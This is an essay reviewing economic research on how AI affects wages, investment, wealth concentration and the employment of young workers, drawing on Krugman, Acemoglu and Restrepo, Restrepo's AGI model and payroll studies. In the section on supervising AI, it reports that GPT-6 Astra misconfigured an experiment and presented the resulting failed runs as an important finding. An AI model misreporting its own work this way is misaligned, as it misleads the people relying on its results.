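In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that AI is lowering demand for labour even before it replaces many workers, because building data centres uses money that would otherwise have gone into things that employ more people. He expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

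Krugman's *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026) argues that AI data centres will draw capital away from uses that employ more people. A typical large campus for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion, according to an estimate he takes from Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, so the same money invested across the rest of the economy would support more than 10,000 jobs. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest data-centre companies to spend over $10 trillion through 2032. Krugman calculates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He expects most of those people to find other work, but at lower pay, because employers will have less need to compete for workers.

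Krugman's figure of ten million lost jobs rests on an average, which is a rough guide to what the economy is giving up. He says that housing is among the hardest-hit investments, and a finished house employs hardly anyone. If data centres mostly displace houses, far fewer than ten million jobs would be lost in the long term, though builders would lose work and rents would probably rise. His figure is more plausible if data centres displace factories.

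The calculation also assumes that the money comes from other investment. In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Krugman (2026) shows that, as a percentage of national output, investment in information processing and software has risen since the start of 2023 while all other business investment has fallen. He thinks the main link is long-term interest rates, because AI companies' borrowing raises rates for everyone when unemployment is low and savings are limited. Higher rates affect builders more than AI companies, because buildings last for decades, while AI chips lose value so fast that interest is a small part of their cost. Data centres also compete with other industries for electricity and memory chips.

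Two trends can diverge without one causing the other. Interest rates were already rising before the AI boom, and demand for offices had weakened as people worked from home. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would need to know how high long-term rates would be without the data centres.

Krugman finds that technology booms don't always squeeze other investment. In the 1990s, investment in technology and other investment both rose, largely because foreigners sent a great deal of money to the United States. He sees no such inflow now. The current boom therefore differs from the last one in its size and in the supply of savings. A railway boom of the same size, at a time of low unemployment and little foreign money, could have the same effect. Krugman's claim is thus about the cause and scale of the squeeze, which works through a mechanism economists already know. He credits Ricardo with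 a similar argument about machinery.

Trammell and Patel fear that workers will stop benefiting from more capital, whereas Krugman argues that workers are worse off because the rest of the economy has less capital for them to use. His argument makes sense only if capital and labour still need each other. It doesn't require AI to be good at replacing people, since useless data centres would hurt wages at least as much. The harm should also be easier to reverse, because money could return to factories and housing if the boom ended. A few months earlier, in June, Krugman doubted in *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026) that AI would do great harm to labour. He changed his mind when he saw how much companies were spending and how few jobs it would create.

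### Share prices and automated work

Wealth in the United States is already very concentrated. The bottom half of households hold less than 3% of it, according to Barr, while the richest 0.1% hold 15%. *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026) quotes a New York Times article by Jennifer Harris, in which the economist Gabriel Zucman told her that 19 households had added $1.8 trillion to their wealth in two years, an average of about $95 billion each. Krugman says the big increase in inequality between 1980 and 2000 was in the gap between high and low earnings, whereas more recently a small group has gained from the assets it owns.

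Capital gains aren't part of national income, so the rise in share prices behind those fortunes doesn't lower the labour share or show that AI has taken money from workers. In a simple model, a share's price is next year's dividend divided by the difference between the return investors require and the dividend growth they expect. With a dividend of $4, a required return of 8% and expected growth of 3%, the price is $80. If investors decide that AI will raise growth to 4%, the price rises to $100. The shareholders' stakes are then worth 25% more, although the company has automated nothing and its profits haven't changed.

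Automation can also enrich owners without raising share prices. Suppose AI lets the company cut its payroll and double its dividend to $8, but rapid growth across the economy has pushed the required return up to 13%. If the dividend is again expected to grow at 3%, the price is still $80. Trammell and Patel likewise predict that dividends will rise but allow that share prices may fall. Anyone who used share prices to measure how much human work AI had replaced would find a large effect in the first example, where there was none, and would miss the large effect in the second.

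When companies gain from automating work, their payrolls should fall relative to sales and their profits should rise to match. Barr said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, according to Reuters, although he saw signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors. If he is right, savings on wages can't yet account for much of the recent growth in the largest fortunes. Expected profits probably explain more of it, along with actual profits from selling chips and other equipment to companies building data centres.

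AI could reduce wage inequality while increasing wealth inequality. If it mainly replaced well-paid office workers, the gap between high and low wages would narrow, but the wealth gap between the owners of AI companies and people who live on a salary would widen.

Fortunes that rest on expectations can disappear if the expectations prove wrong, as happened when technology shares crashed in 2000. Until then, their owners can sell shares or borrow against them, and spend the money on politics or on buying more of the companies and machines that would matter most under full automation. In Trammell and Patel's account, the people who are richest when the transition to full automation begins have the best chance of owning nearly everything afterwards. A boom in share prices today could therefore affect how wealth is distributed later, even if AI has so far replaced very few workers.

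## Work: whether new jobs will again replace automated ones

How much income AI moves from workers to owners depends partly on whether displaced workers find other work that pays as well. After earlier waves of automation, most displaced workers, or at least their children, eventually did, because people kept finding work that machines couldn't do. Economists disagree about whether this will continue, but many analyse the question with the same model.

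### Tasks, output and wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks, each of which a firm can give to people or capital. A hospital's billing clerks, for example, code treatments, send invoices, chase late payments and argue with insurers. A better keyboard might make the clerks better at coding, but software that codes treatments moves the task from labour to capital, which directly reduces demand for clerks.

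But hospitals buy such software to save money. If the savings let a hospital open another ward, it will need more nurses and more staff to dispute claims with insurers. Higher output therefore raises demand for the tasks that people still do. New tasks further increase demand for workers, as when the hospital hires someone to audit the software or run video appointments. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the effect of new tasks the reinstatement effect, because it restores labour's place in production.

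In the simplest version of the model, firms spend a fixed fraction of their costs on each task, whatever its price. Labour's share of income then equals the share of tasks that people do, so

wage = labour's share of tasks × output per worker

Suppose people do 0.7 of the tasks and output per worker is 100. The wage is the product of the two, 70. Automation then reduces labour's share of tasks to 0.6. If output per worker rises by 10%, the wage falls to 66, about 6% lower than before. If output per worker rises by 20%, the wage increases to 72, about 3% higher than before. Output per worker must rise by about 17% to keep the wage at 70. New tasks for people reduce the rise needed. If they bring labour's share back up to 0.65, a 10% rise in output per worker increases the wage to 71.5.

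As automation proceeds, each equal drop in labor's share of output requires a larger percentage rise in output to keep wages steady. A drop from 0.5 to 0.4 requires output to rise 25%, and a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 requires it to double.

Whether output rises enough depends on how much cheaper the machines are than workers. In this version of the model, with a fixed stock of machines, output rises by 17% only if machines do the newly automated tasks for about a fifth of what workers would cost. Software that does a clerk's job for 5% less still replaces the clerk but adds almost nothing to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies, and by this reasoning mediocre AI could be worse for wages than highly capable AI.

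However, owners build more machines, which raises output again and makes workers relatively scarce. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, describes wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages can fall while automation is ahead and recover once capital catches up, much as Allen thinks they did after Engels' pause.

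Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how displacement and new tasks each affected demand for labour in the United States, using changes in labour's share of income within each industry. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks increased it by 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, the reduction from displacement rose to 0.70% a year, while the increase from new tasks fell to 0.35%. Over those thirty years, the difference left demand for labour about 10% lower than it would have been if new tasks had kept up with displacement. They assumed that in any five-year period an industry is either automating or creating new tasks, so their method misses cases where the two offset each other within an industry.

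If these estimates are right, the creation of new tasks fell behind automation decades before ChatGPT. People who expect AI to replace jobs faster than new ones appear are therefore predicting that an existing gap will widen, which is a claim about scale, unless they also think AI will do the new tasks itself.

### Why people might stay in work

The historical case for optimism is that by 2018 most people worked in professions that didn't exist in 1940 and that nobody then could have listed. Being unable to think of future jobs is therefore weak evidence that there won't be any.

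Supervising AI may be one source of new jobs. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people will increasingly decide what AI systems should aim for, verify their work and accept legal liability for it. Without enough checking, AI agents may produce work that looks valuable but isn't, and the damage accumulates as the economy builds on it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give a small example of a mistake that somebody had to notice. At Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed those models too little text to work with, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and it then reported the failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

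It is unclear how many jobs would come from checking AI's work and taking legal responsibility for it. One experienced person might check the output of fifty agents, and better AI could take over much of the checking. The need for a legally responsible person is more durable because it depends on law. A legislature can require a licensed engineer to sign off every bridge even if software finds more faults than the engineer does. But signing off a design takes less time than producing one, so the profession might survive with far fewer people in it.

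People may also keep the tasks that are hardest to automate. Korinek and Suh model automation as advancing from simple tasks to more complex ones. If there are enough very complex tasks, wages rise forever, because people always have valuable work left and more capital to do it with. If there aren't, machines eventually do every task. In their "aggressive" scenario this happens within five years, and the economy grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual. The result depends on how much work is too complex for today's machines, which nobody has measured.

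Some customers want a person to perform, serve or care for them, and Imas expects spending on such work to grow. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, accepts that hospitality, live performance and entertainment may stay in human hands, but doubts that people will insist on a human whatever the alternative. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child far better medical care because it lacked "the human touch". His examples are strongest where patients care mainly about getting well, and weaker for a wedding singer or a priest, whose being human may be much of what people are paying for.

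### Comparative advantage and the living wage

One argument for continued employment relies on comparative advantage, the principle Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. The argument doesn't require people to be better than AI at anything.

Suppose a server can write 100 reports or answer 20 customers' calls in an hour, and a person can write one report or answer one call in that time. The company gives up five reports for each call the server answers, but only one for each call the person answers. It therefore gets more done when the person takes calls and the server spends more of its time on reports, even though the server is faster at both.

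In the example, if an hour on the server costs $40, the server can answer each call for $2, so no employer will pay more than $2 an hour to a person who answers one call an hour. Writing reports would pay the person even less, about 40 cents an hour. Comparative advantage determines which job pays the person more, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum level of pay.

If a better model lets the server answer 100 calls an hour, each call costs 40 cents and the person's maximum wage falls by four fifths, even though they are as good at the job as before. Comparative advantage comes from differences in *relative* ability, so a person loses when AI improves fastest at the task where it used to be weakest.

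A fall in the price of computing has a different effect. If the original server cost $4 an hour, the person would earn only 20 cents for answering a call. But reports would also cost a tenth as much, so an hour's pay would still buy five of them. It would buy far less land to live on, or anything else that cheap computing can't make plentiful. Whether the wage supports a household depends on how much of the household's spending goes to such things.

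Even the job is less certain than the textbook version suggests. An employer has to provide a desk, train the worker and correct mistakes, and these costs might exceed $2 an hour. A minimum wage could also make the server cheaper to use than the person, who would then be left without a job.

### The comparison with horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, predicted in the early 1980s that people would become less important to production, as horses had in farming after the tractor arrived.

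The comparison with horses is uncomfortable because horses benefited from earlier machines. Railways replaced some long-distance wagons in nineteenth-century America, but they also carried far more goods, which horses had to haul to and from the stations, so the number of horses grew. By 1900, there were decades of evidence that steam power created work for horses. Then the internal combustion engine took over both hauling and ploughing, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million early in the twentieth century to about 3 million by 1960.

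Horses were in the same position as the person earning $2 an hour. They could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but tractors ploughed so cheaply that a horse's work on most farms was worth less than its feed, stabling and care.

Leontief's comparison between workers and horses has limits. Farmers kept horses mainly for their strength, whereas people can learn thousands of kinds of work, so AI would have to do a very wide range of work before it left them with nothing else to do. People can also own shares in the machines that replace them, and can vote to tax the owners. These last two differences offer ways to live without a good wage, but they don't show that people will still be able to earn one. People are worse placed in one respect, because breeders responded to the tractor by breeding fewer horses, while the workers whose skills lose their value are already alive.

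### Restrepo's "We Won't be Missed"

Restrepo, who has served on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, gives a more precise account of what could happen to wages, and it is less bleak than the fate of horses. He assumes that researchers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with enough computing. He also assumes that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit.

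He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. Unless people or machines do more of it, output stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. He suggests it may include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts, design and hospitality, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

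Restrepo proves that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. The number of people is roughly fixed while computing grows, so any bottleneck work that only people did would hold back everything else. Its price would rise until automating it was worthwhile. He also uses this argument to answer those who think comparative advantage will reserve essential tasks for people. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one can make both goods and set their relative price, as the server did with reports and calls.

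If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of computing, H is the computing it would take to replicate everyone's work, and A is what a unit of computing produces. People and computing add to each other's output and no longer multiply it, as in the equation for perfect substitution that Albrecht's argument turned on. Each worker earns A times the computing needed to replicate the most demanding task that worker can do. Labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). As Q grows, this share falls towards zero while the wage stays where it is.

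This limit also applies to pay for supplementary work, because firms would automate the work if pay rose above the cost of doing it with computing. Restrepo expects some of this work to stay human because plenty of people are available to do it cheaply.

He puts the computing capacity of today's economy at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers together match at most 100,000 brains. At the lower estimate, the brains of four billion workers perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations a second. Computing capacity would have to double about 15 times to match them, and another six or seven times to push labour's share below 1%. Brains are a poor unit of comparison, since a chatbot can draft a contract with far less computing than a lawyer's brain uses. On these figures, though, the cap on wages could take a long time to bind across the whole economy,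 even if AGI arrived soon.

Restrepo also argues that workers' total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AGI, work as people used to and be better off.

He acknowledges that this fails if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Korinek and Suh find that fixed resources such as minerals could eventually halt growth and make wages collapse. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of energy and even usable land, and that total income from everything except computing would still rise. That total includes rent, though, so it could rise while tenants became poorer.

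The zone would also need hospitals, machinery and offices. Restrepo's starting economy contains only labour, so his workers can leave with everything they need. Actual workers would have to rent most of what they need from owners who might earn more by building data centres. A guarantee about total wages also doesn't protect any particular worker, because the total can hold steady while an accountant loses half her pay and a plumber gains the same amount.

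*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes the assumption about cost. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find effortless, such as walking or handling objects, often need enormous amounts of computing, while mathematics needs relatively little. If physical bottleneck work is expensive enough to automate, people could go on doing it for a very long time and keep a substantial share of income. They would keep that share indefinitely only if some of the work were impossible to automate or computing stopped growing. The objection therefore affects when Restrepo's outcome arrives more than whether it does, though the timing may matter more to someone choosing a career.

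Restrepo ends with the loss that his paper's title refers to. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes, their absence would hardly affect living standards.

### A gradual transition or a jagged one

How automation affects workers depends on what limits it. Restrepo finds that if computing is scarce, firms automate a task only when they have enough computing to make it worthwhile. A worker's pay declines while some of their tasks are being automated, but the adjustment is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful but know-how is lacking, firms automate each task as soon as an AI system can do it. Pay for the people who did that task can then drop suddenly, while people whose tasks AI still can't do earn large temporary premiums. Once AI can do every task that uses a particular skill, pay for that skill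 has to fall because its scarcity no longer makes it more valuable.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to change slowly whichever ingredient is scarce. The evidence from 2026 shows fast progress in what AI can do and much less progress in handing whole jobs over to it.

The change would probably appear first at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives figures on the company's own researchers. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for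 problems and 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the agents. The success rate could rise because researchers learned which tasks agents handle well, or fall because they started delegating harder ones.

In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical, and researchers might give up fewer colleagues in practice, but the answer is still an unusually direct sign that skilled workers see AI as a substitute for other skilled workers. The median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or roughly $600,000 over a working year, so Restrepo's cap on wages is high for now.

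Epoch AI applied a stricter test by giving AI models work its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grading the results as it would an employee's. In October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues consider that a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

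AI could improve rapidly with little effect on employment, partly because its work can score well on a test without being good enough to use. An employer who has to find and fix the errors in a report still needs someone who could have written it. Once AI's work on a given task is acceptable, the effect may come all at once. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Even if AI improves steadily, people in an occupation could see no effect for years and then a sudden loss of work, which resembles the more jagged of Restrepo's two transitions.

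In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by a definition that covers most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

Programming offers an example of Amdahl's law, one of Amodei's two reasons for hope. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). People still had to decide what to build, review it and test it, and those tasks may protect jobs for a while. But downloads did not rise to match the additional software. If weak demand, rather than slow review, kept releases from rising as much as coding activity, the findings are less reassuring about jobs.

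### How quickly people and firms are adopting AI

People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. In August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, about 55% of working-age Americans used it, according to surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. About 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995.

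Comparing the adoption of AI with that of personal computers favours AI, because a personal computer cost thousands of dollars and a chatbot can be free. The comparison also counts a person who asks for one recipe a week the same as a lawyer who uses AI all day. For employment, the more relevant comparison is with how long firms took to reorganise work around computers, which surveys of users can't measure.

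Data on AI agents are more relevant because people use agents to delegate work as well as to ask questions. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's own records to study its agent Codex. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development, Codex's original market. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. Almost everyone at OpenAI used it, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June as in the previous November.

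That output is machine-generated text and code, so it is a poor measure of how much useful legal work got done. Johnston and colleagues also found lower and more uneven adoption outside OpenAI. OpenAI is a very unusual workplace because it sells agents, employs many of the people who build them and doesn't have to pay list prices for them. Its experience shows how quickly an organisation can adopt AI agents when it faces almost no obstacles. Most employers have older software, cautious lawyers and customers who expect to speak to a person, all of which can slow adoption.

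The 2026 evidence therefore narrows Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will diffuse slowly, but doesn't refute it. Since people have not been slow to try AI, the argument now depends on firms being slow to rebuild their work around it, as factory owners were with electricity.

### Expert forecasts

Forecasters give much later dates for AI mastering office work than the most alarming predictions might suggest. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

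Serious displacement could still come much sooner than these dates. "Every occupation" and the 90th percentile are both very demanding standards. A translator can lose a job to software that is worse than the best translators, and half of all office occupations could shrink long before AI mastered the last one. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs and the panel's median could both be right. The panel also answered before the release of the models that Epoch tested in the autumn, though a few months' progress is a weak reason to move a forecast by decades.

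Whether the optimistic or pessimistic account of work is right depends mostly on when AI reaches the milestone. If experts are right about 2050, people will still do some office work for a couple of decades, and new tasks could accumulate there. If the milestone came in five years, workers would have to find new occupations while AI was learning to do them.

### What would show that new tasks had stopped keeping pace

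The clearest sign that new jobs were no longer replacing automated ones would be several years in which output per worker grew strongly while working-age people did less paid work and real hourly pay fell for workers of similar age and skill. In the simple wage equation, labour's share of tasks would then be falling faster than output per worker was rising. A recession doesn't usually produce that combination, because output falls along with employment. Neither a rise in unemployment nor a fall in labour's share of income would be enough evidence, since both can have other causes.

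That evidence might come late, particularly if wages rise for a time before they collapse, as they can in Kulveit and colleagues' model. Counting new kinds of jobs might give an earlier warning. If 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that hadn't existed in 1940, and the change was steady, then about 11% of jobs at any time were in professions less than ten years old. If that share fell to 3% or 4% while firms automated existing work at least as fast as before, new tasks would no longer be replacing the old ones, even if most people still had jobs. Official lists of occupations take years to recognise new professions, so researchers would probably have to look for them first in job adverts, then check that employers were filling those jobs with people.

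## Work: what the employment data show so far

If AI software drafts the reports that trainees used to draft, a firm can recruit fewer trainees without dismissing anyone, and people looking for a first professional job will feel the effect before existing employees do. Much of the research on AI and employment therefore focuses on workers in their early twenties, and one study of them, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, is the subject of much of the debate.

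### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that employ over 26 million people. Their main sample includes only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that new ADP clients aren't counted as new hiring. It covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the scores that the OpenAI-led team published in 2023. Software developers and customer service representatives are highly exposed, while nursing aides are not.

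The data show no mass displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the group of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

The exception is workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both started at 100, they ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The headline figure of 19% is therefore a gap between two sets of young workers, not a share of jobs lost to AI. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

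The gap arises mainly because employers hire fewer young people for exposed work. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. That rate should have risen if firms were dismissing young employees to make room for AI. The people affected are therefore mostly applicants who were never hired, and the jobs they would have filled can't be identified. Base pay has hardly diverged, though the data exclude bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

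Some of the evidence points to AI in particular. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether people use it to automate a task or to help them do it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, a one-standard-deviation increase in use for automation was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth, and the association shrank steadily with age. Using Claude for help had no such association for young workers and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Yin and Ogut found that conversation records are an unreliable basis for ranking occupations, but the result for young workers changed little when Brynjolfsson and colleagues switched to later records that include business use. The fall in employment was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19% for the most exposed group. Those states may have other things in common, such as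 more remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend on it. But those occupations also employ many graduates, and once the researchers accounted for that, the pattern was no longer statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it.

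### How 16% became 19%

The headline figure rose from 13% in August 2025 to 16% that November and 19% in August 2026, but the first two numbers measure something different from the third. In the earlier versions, Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks to each firm by comparing exposed and less exposed young workers at the same firm in the same month. If a bank stopped recruiting because its profits had fallen, comparing its trainee analysts with young workers at other firms would make the drop in hiring look like an effect of AI, but comparing them with the bank's own young security guards would not, because the bank had stopped hiring both.

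The 2026 version leads with the simple gap between the two groups of young workers, which requires no statistical model. By that measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The within-firm estimate has become weaker. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues have changed how they fill in missing titles and match titles to exposure scores. When they apply the first version's rules about which firms to include to the latest data, the shortfall in the most exposed group is about 5%, which they cannot distinguish from zero. Looser rules give a shortfall of about 7%, which they can distinguish from zero. In the second most exposed group, the shortfall is 11% or 12% under either set of rules. This pattern fits poorly with the AI explanation, because the most exposed occupations should show the largest effect. The simple gap is large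 and growing but does little to rule out other explanations. The within-firm estimate does more to rule them out, but it is smaller and depends on details of the method.

### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that differ in exposure to AI but are similar in some other respect. The table shows employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, from November 2022 to June 2026. The two columns use firms that ADP's records cover continuously since 2018 and since 2021, respectively.

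| What the comparison allows for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work, judged from job adverts | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The best-known objection comes from two economists at Google, which sells AI. In *The Trouble with Timing* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet blame the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases for the fall in employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs. They point out that almost half of the fall had already happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, and doubt that employers could have replaced people with a new chatbot so quickly. The Fed raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios'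 *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

Allowing for interest rates barely changes the result in the payroll data. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI, so higher rates should have narrowed the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software firms and banks. Even so, rates are a poor explanation for the gap, because it kept widening after they had come down.

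A broader version of the objection is that slow hiring in general is to blame. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which employers keep the staff they have and create few vacancies. This hurts people without jobs far more than people with them. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo makes a similar case, according to Fortune (2026). Slow hiring could even explain why young people in exposed work suffer most. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people who do them start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze keeps them from starting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

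Job adverts offer some support to both sides. In May 2026, there were 7.5% fewer American adverts for entry-level jobs than a year earlier, but 14.7% more for senior jobs, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026). A general hiring freeze should have reduced both. But people with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs, more than any other group, so some graduates may be losing out to older applicants rather than to software. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes 45% of the fall in the share of young people in work, and a third of the rise in their unemployment rate, to AI-related changes in demand.

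Remote work is the non-AI explanation for weak junior hiring that economists have found hardest to dismiss. Beginners are harder to train and supervise remotely, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer experienced applicants. Researchers at the New York Fed calculated that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic, according to 4 Corner Resources. The Harvard economist David Deming also favours this explanation. He told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release.

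The New York researchers also compared younger and older workers in occupations with the same exposure to AI and still found a gap in unemployment, The Daily Upside reports. This is weaker evidence against AI as the cause of the gap than it may seem. If AI does a junior analyst's work but not a senior analyst's, the two will fare differently even though their occupation has a single exposure score.

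In the payroll data, controlling for remote work narrows the gap only slightly. Young workers also fared worse in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. But Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work largely accounted for the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis with the ADP payroll records and got the opposite result. By 2025, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a junior share of new hires about 1.5 percentage points lower than in 2019, while remote work was associated with a slightly higher share. The size of the AI effect depends on the starting year, since the equivalent figure for 2018 was already 0.6 points below that for 2019. The disagreement seems to come from differences in the data or in how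 each team defines junior workers, and it remains unresolved.

A slump in the technology sector is easier to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Technology firms were cutting back after the pandemic, and a 2022 change in American tax law stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. If either explained the gap, leaving out technology firms and computer occupations should shrink it. But leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference, and leaving out technology firms makes the gap only slightly smaller.

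Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result much more. It halves the estimate in one sample and cuts it by more than two thirds in the other, where it is no longer statistically significant. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may be best at work that requires a degree, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. These possibilities are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range. Their best evidence that education doesn't fully explain the result is that, in occupations with few graduates, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least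 exposed.

Trends older than generative AI also make it harder to blame AI alone for young workers' difficulties. During the pandemic, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose sharply relative to the least exposed. By mid-2020 it was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen about 30 points. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, returning relative employment roughly to its starting level by November 2022. A return to normal does not explain the other 17 points, which came later. Graduates' broader difficulties began before the pandemic. Raderman, in a guest post for the research group Employ America, notes that recent graduates have usually had a higher unemployment rate than the rest of the labour force since late 2018, after decades of having a lower one.

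Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that none of interest rates, remote work or the technology slump is enough to explain the gap, but that education and earlier trends leave doubt about how much of it is due to AI. Brynjolfsson told *Fortune* that "whatever it is, it's not going away." *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) describes its findings as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

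### Graduates in the national surveys

ADP's clients may also not resemble other employers. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by about 13 percentage points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it grew by only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

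The two sources agree closely about professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing almost 25 points *faster* in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers explain some of this. But young people who would once have joined a bank may also now be doing office work for a hospital that isn't in the payroll sample. In that case AI, or whatever else caused the gap, has moved many of them to other industries without leaving them unemployed.

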